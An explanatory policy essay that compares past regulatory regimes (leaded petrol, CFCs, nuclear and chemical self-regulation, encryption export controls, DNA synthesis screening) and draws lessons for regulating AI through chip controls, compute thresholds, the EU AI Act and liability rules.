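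A *chokepoint* is an input or step that all producers need and few suppliers control. Helmet rules in hockey are product standards. Batch auctions in share trading would be a rarer kind of rule that leaves firms free to race but makes winning almost worthless.

### Lead in American petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Studies later linked lead to lower intelligence in children and high blood pressure in adults. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the United States removed lead from petrol with a product standard, then tradable permits and finally a ban.

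The standard applied to cars. From the 1975 model year, new cars had catalytic converters and needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the converters. Leaded petrol would have disappeared slowly as people scrapped their old cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sped this up by limiting how much lead refineries could add. It allowed 1.1 grams in each gallon of leaded petrol from late 1982, 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 grams from 1986.

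Refineries could meet the limit jointly by trading. If one refinery made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams of lead in each when the limit was 1.1, it had 20 million grams to spare. Another refinery with the same output could buy them and use 1.3 grams a gallon. At a cent a gram, roughly the highest price in the early years, this would have cost $200,000. The buyers were often small refineries that lacked the equipment to replace lead, which many large ones already had. From 1985 refineries could also save unused rights for later.

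By mid-1987, the rights traded equalled more than half of all the lead in use. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving rights together cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with holding every refinery to the same limit. This is an estimate, because the EPA never collected full price records.

Trading also helped the limits survive. President Reagan's government had considered relaxing them, but new evidence on health made that difficult, and large refiners that had already paid for new equipment realised that strict limits would help them against smaller rivals. Permits gave small refineries a way to comply. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, describes this consensus as more important than the savings.

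The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries. But the limit was an average per gallon, so anyone who mixed alcohol into leaded petrol lowered the average and earned rights they could sell. By early 1985 about 300 blenders, mainly large service stations, were reporting trades, and a year later there were twice as many. Their reports were full of errors, and some sellers of invalid rights may have vanished before anyone noticed. Blending did replace some lead cheaply, though, so it was not simply a loophole.

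The rules on refineries account for about 36 per cent of the fall in lead in petrol between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from the replacement of old cars. The EPA expected the final cut to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, not counting the effects on blood pressure. It banned lead in petrol in 1996, when hardly any remained.

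### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a national ban would have achieved little if production had moved abroad. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to a complete phase-out and brought the deadline for rich countries forward to the end of 1995.

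Companies insisted at the time that they had no acceptable alternative to CFCs, although many accounts say the phase-out was easy because substitutes were ready. American equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential substitutes. After the treaty, patents rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to those mentioning similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, we would expect them to have rushed to patent them in 1987, but the counts rose gradually.

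Chemists had known for decades about the molecules that could replace CFCs, but they still had to find out which were toxic and how to redesign refrigerators to use them. Recycling CFCs and replacing spray cans with pumps were cheap from the start. The treaty could therefore begin with a modest cut and tighten as research made the substitutes usable.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. A more expensive substitute would have sold poorly while rivals still offered CFCs, and a ban on everyone's CFCs solved that problem.

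The negotiators also had to prevent trade from undermining the limits. European governments wanted to limit only production. Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output, so it could have met its own needs by exporting less and left its customers short, according to a recollection of the talks published by ADST. The final treaty limited production and also consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. A member that made 100 tons and sold 20 to an outsider then counted as consuming 100 tons, not 80, so it had a reason to press its customer to join. Members also restricted imports from outsiders.

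Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and money to help them do it. The budget of the treaty's Multilateral Fund grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, find that the fund was key to persuading China to ratify and comply. The United States began taxing the chemicals in 1990, at first at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs, which made substitutes more attractive before the ban took effect.

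By 2011 the treaty's 197 members had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). But emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists measuring the air traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Few other treaties ban something that researchers can detect from another country.

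### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1984 a leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and five years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Both industries acted because the public did not distinguish between careful and careless companies, so one company's accident hurt them all.

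Responsible Care recommended more than 100 practices but required few results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose by how much, and using less office paper could have been enough. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured the programme's effect on pollution. They weighted each factory's releases of about 250 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with that expected for a factory of its size and industry. Members started out dirtier than other companies and improved no faster between 1990 and 1996. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme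 failed to help than that it did harm.

The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period, so an association could have pointed to real progress that its programme had not caused. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have put more pressure on companies outside it by drawing attention to them. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside checks. These changes came too late to affect the study's results, but they addressed part of its criticism.

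INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including staff from other operators, to inspect every nuclear plant about every two years. Once a year its president gathers the operators' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot, and a plant that gets a 5 must shut down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a model for oil companies, describes two further sources of pressure. The operators' insurer charges higher premiums for plants with poor grades and would consider dropping a company that left INPO. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

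In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and were dissatisfied with the owner's response. The NRC ordered the plant to close. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

American reactors have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC was regulating them throughout. INPO also had an easier task because most of its members were local monopolies when it began. Unlike chemical companies, they could spend more on safety without losing customers to competitors that spent less.

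New reactor companies may test how much INPO's success depended on those conditions. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. At the same time, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture strong.

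### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon. It generally let companies export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in about 2.3 years, and every 128-bit key in about 10^22 years.

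A rival to the American software companies needed only programmers and published mathematics, so those companies were less of a chokepoint than their dominance of the market suggested. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 other countries, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. A group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, but it listed the products by name, so others could check the count.

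The controls helped some foreign companies get started. The German firm Brokat sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had also cost American companies sales of other software.

The government gave way in stages. It allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to most countries in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed keys of any length for most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled against the controls on free speech grounds.

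The policy probably had some effect before it collapsed. A 1996 government study found that American software still led world markets and that the controls might have discouraged companies from improving its security. If so, they delayed strong encryption for ordinary users everywhere, including Americans. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and attackers could trick a browser into using it. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

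### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they choose, which saves them months of work but could also help someone build a dangerous virus. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Several large suppliers agreed to do this in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

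Even when coverage is high, a determined buyer needs only one supplier in the other 20 per cent. Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Laboratories can avoid ordering sequences from a supplier by buying benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA.

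At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, and a Senate bill in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department write rules requiring American suppliers to screen. Companies that already screen have good reason to support such laws, because they pay for checks that their cheaper competitors can skip.

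### What the successful rules had in common

| Case | Parties to bind | Affordable way to comply | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of staying outside or cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol: worked** | About 250 refineries, then 600 blenders | Yes | Mostly | Federal penalties |
| **CFCs: worked** | A few large producers, nearly all countries | For some uses; others needed research | Yes, even from the air | Lost trade and aid |
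| **INPO: probably worked** | All US nuclear operators | Yes | Yes, by inspection | Higher premiums, possible closure |
| **Responsible Care: no measurable benefit** | About 180 companies | Varied | Poorly | Almost none |
| **Encryption: failed** | Programmers anywhere | No, buyers wanted strong products | Poorly | None for foreign firms |
| **DNA screening: incomplete** | Suppliers worldwide | Yes | Only by test orders | Little |

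The number of parties seems to matter less than one might expect. The EPA succeeded with hundreds of refineries and blenders, while an association of about 180 chemical companies achieved nothing measurable. In each success, someone other than the company could find a breach and make it expensive, and most companies could comply without giving up their business. Six well-known cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, especially as the features tended to occur together.

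Large companies also stood to gain from two of the successful rules. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and the big refiners had already bought their equipment. The leading AI companies' interest in the regulation they ask for is therefore a reason to examine its details, but it does not show that the regulation would be bad for the public.

### Chips as a chokepoint

AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Unlike American encryption software, a chip factory can't be copied over the internet, so this chokepoint is much harder to get around.

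The American export controls on chips still have gaps. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Washington restricted the H800 in October 2023. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries and bought smuggled ones. The alcohol blenders had also exploited the wording of a limit, although they helped to remove lead.

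Better algorithms weaken the controls even if no chips get through. If efficiency improves by a factor m each year, a developer with only 1/k of the computing power it wants can do the same training after a delay of

ln k / ln m years

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has to wait about 15 months to reach the same ability. If efficiency only triples each year, it has to wait 25 months. This assumes that the developer learns the new methods as quickly as everyone else. Because the leaders use those methods too, chip controls can keep a rival behind for as long as the controls hold, but they are much less useful for keeping a particular ability out of everyone's reach.

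### Thresholds that age

Regulators also use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models a rule should cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to write into law, spares small companies, and lets developers know before training starts whether they will cross it.

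But as algorithms improve, models at the compute threshold become more capable each year. At the same sixfold rate, developers could within two years match a model that takes 10^26 operations today while staying below even the European threshold. By Kaplan's figures, a duty limited to models above 10^26 operations would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A regulator that kept lowering the threshold would bind many more developers. California's law partly avoids this by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is a reasonable sign of who can afford safety tests, but a poor guide to what a small company's model can do. The EU lets the Commission add a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it. This is probably the better solution if officials have the expertise to judge those abilities.

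### The EU's powers and how far they reach

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

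These powers reach foreign companies because they apply to any company that sells in the market. A company may follow the strict rule everywhere if that costs less than making two versions. Scholars call this the *Brussels effect*. For example, the EU required phones sold from the end of 2024 to charge through USB-C, and Apple changed the iPhone worldwide in 2023. Safety testing of AI models could spread in the same way, because a test done for Europe also covers the same model when it is sold elsewhere.

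Safeguards are easier to confine to one region, since a developer can switch off a feature by location. A company can also keep its product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its open-weight models from European users, blaming unclear rules. If a market with strict rules is too small or too costly to serve, those rules may change what people there can buy without changing what companies develop.

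The AI Act also applies less to work inside a laboratory. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it covers a developer's own use of an unreleased model less clearly. But AI that helps to build the next AI would do much of its work before release. Open-weight models are another difficulty, because the Commission can fine the developer and order it to stop distribution but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

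The U.S. House committees that documented the use of Chinese open-weight models recommended a narrower rule, which would bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The rule would directly bind only companies that work for the government or run critical systems. Its effects could spread further, because a contractor may not want to use one system for the government and another for everyone else. But the rule would depend on a model's origin, so companies could replace a barred model with an American one that has the same abilities and equally weak safeguards. The rule would do more to reduce dependence on China than to slow AI development.

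### Who pays after an accident

Under liability, a company that expects to pay for harm will look for safeguards itself, so officials don't need to know which ones work. The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the developer's owners, so they would refuse to spend $100 million on it.

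Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap if the insurer has enough money and can inspect what it insures. INPO's grades gave the nuclear insurer information about the plants, but that insurer mainly covers damage to the operators' own property, and American law limits what operators owe the public. An AI developer might lose little of its own property in an accident that cost others billions, so it would have less reason to buy cover voluntarily. Insurers also lack a long record of AI accidents to base premiums on. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general business policies.

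Victims also have to prove who harmed them and how. New EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, presume that its product was defective. These powers should help a person injured by a faulty medical program more than the victims of a cyberattack, whose attackers may have used an open-weight model that several companies had altered. The rules also exempt free software supplied outside any business.

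The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay for part of the larger risk while they still had the money. Courts would have to make difficult estimates of how close each accident came to catastrophe, but they could award these damages before any catastrophe had happened.
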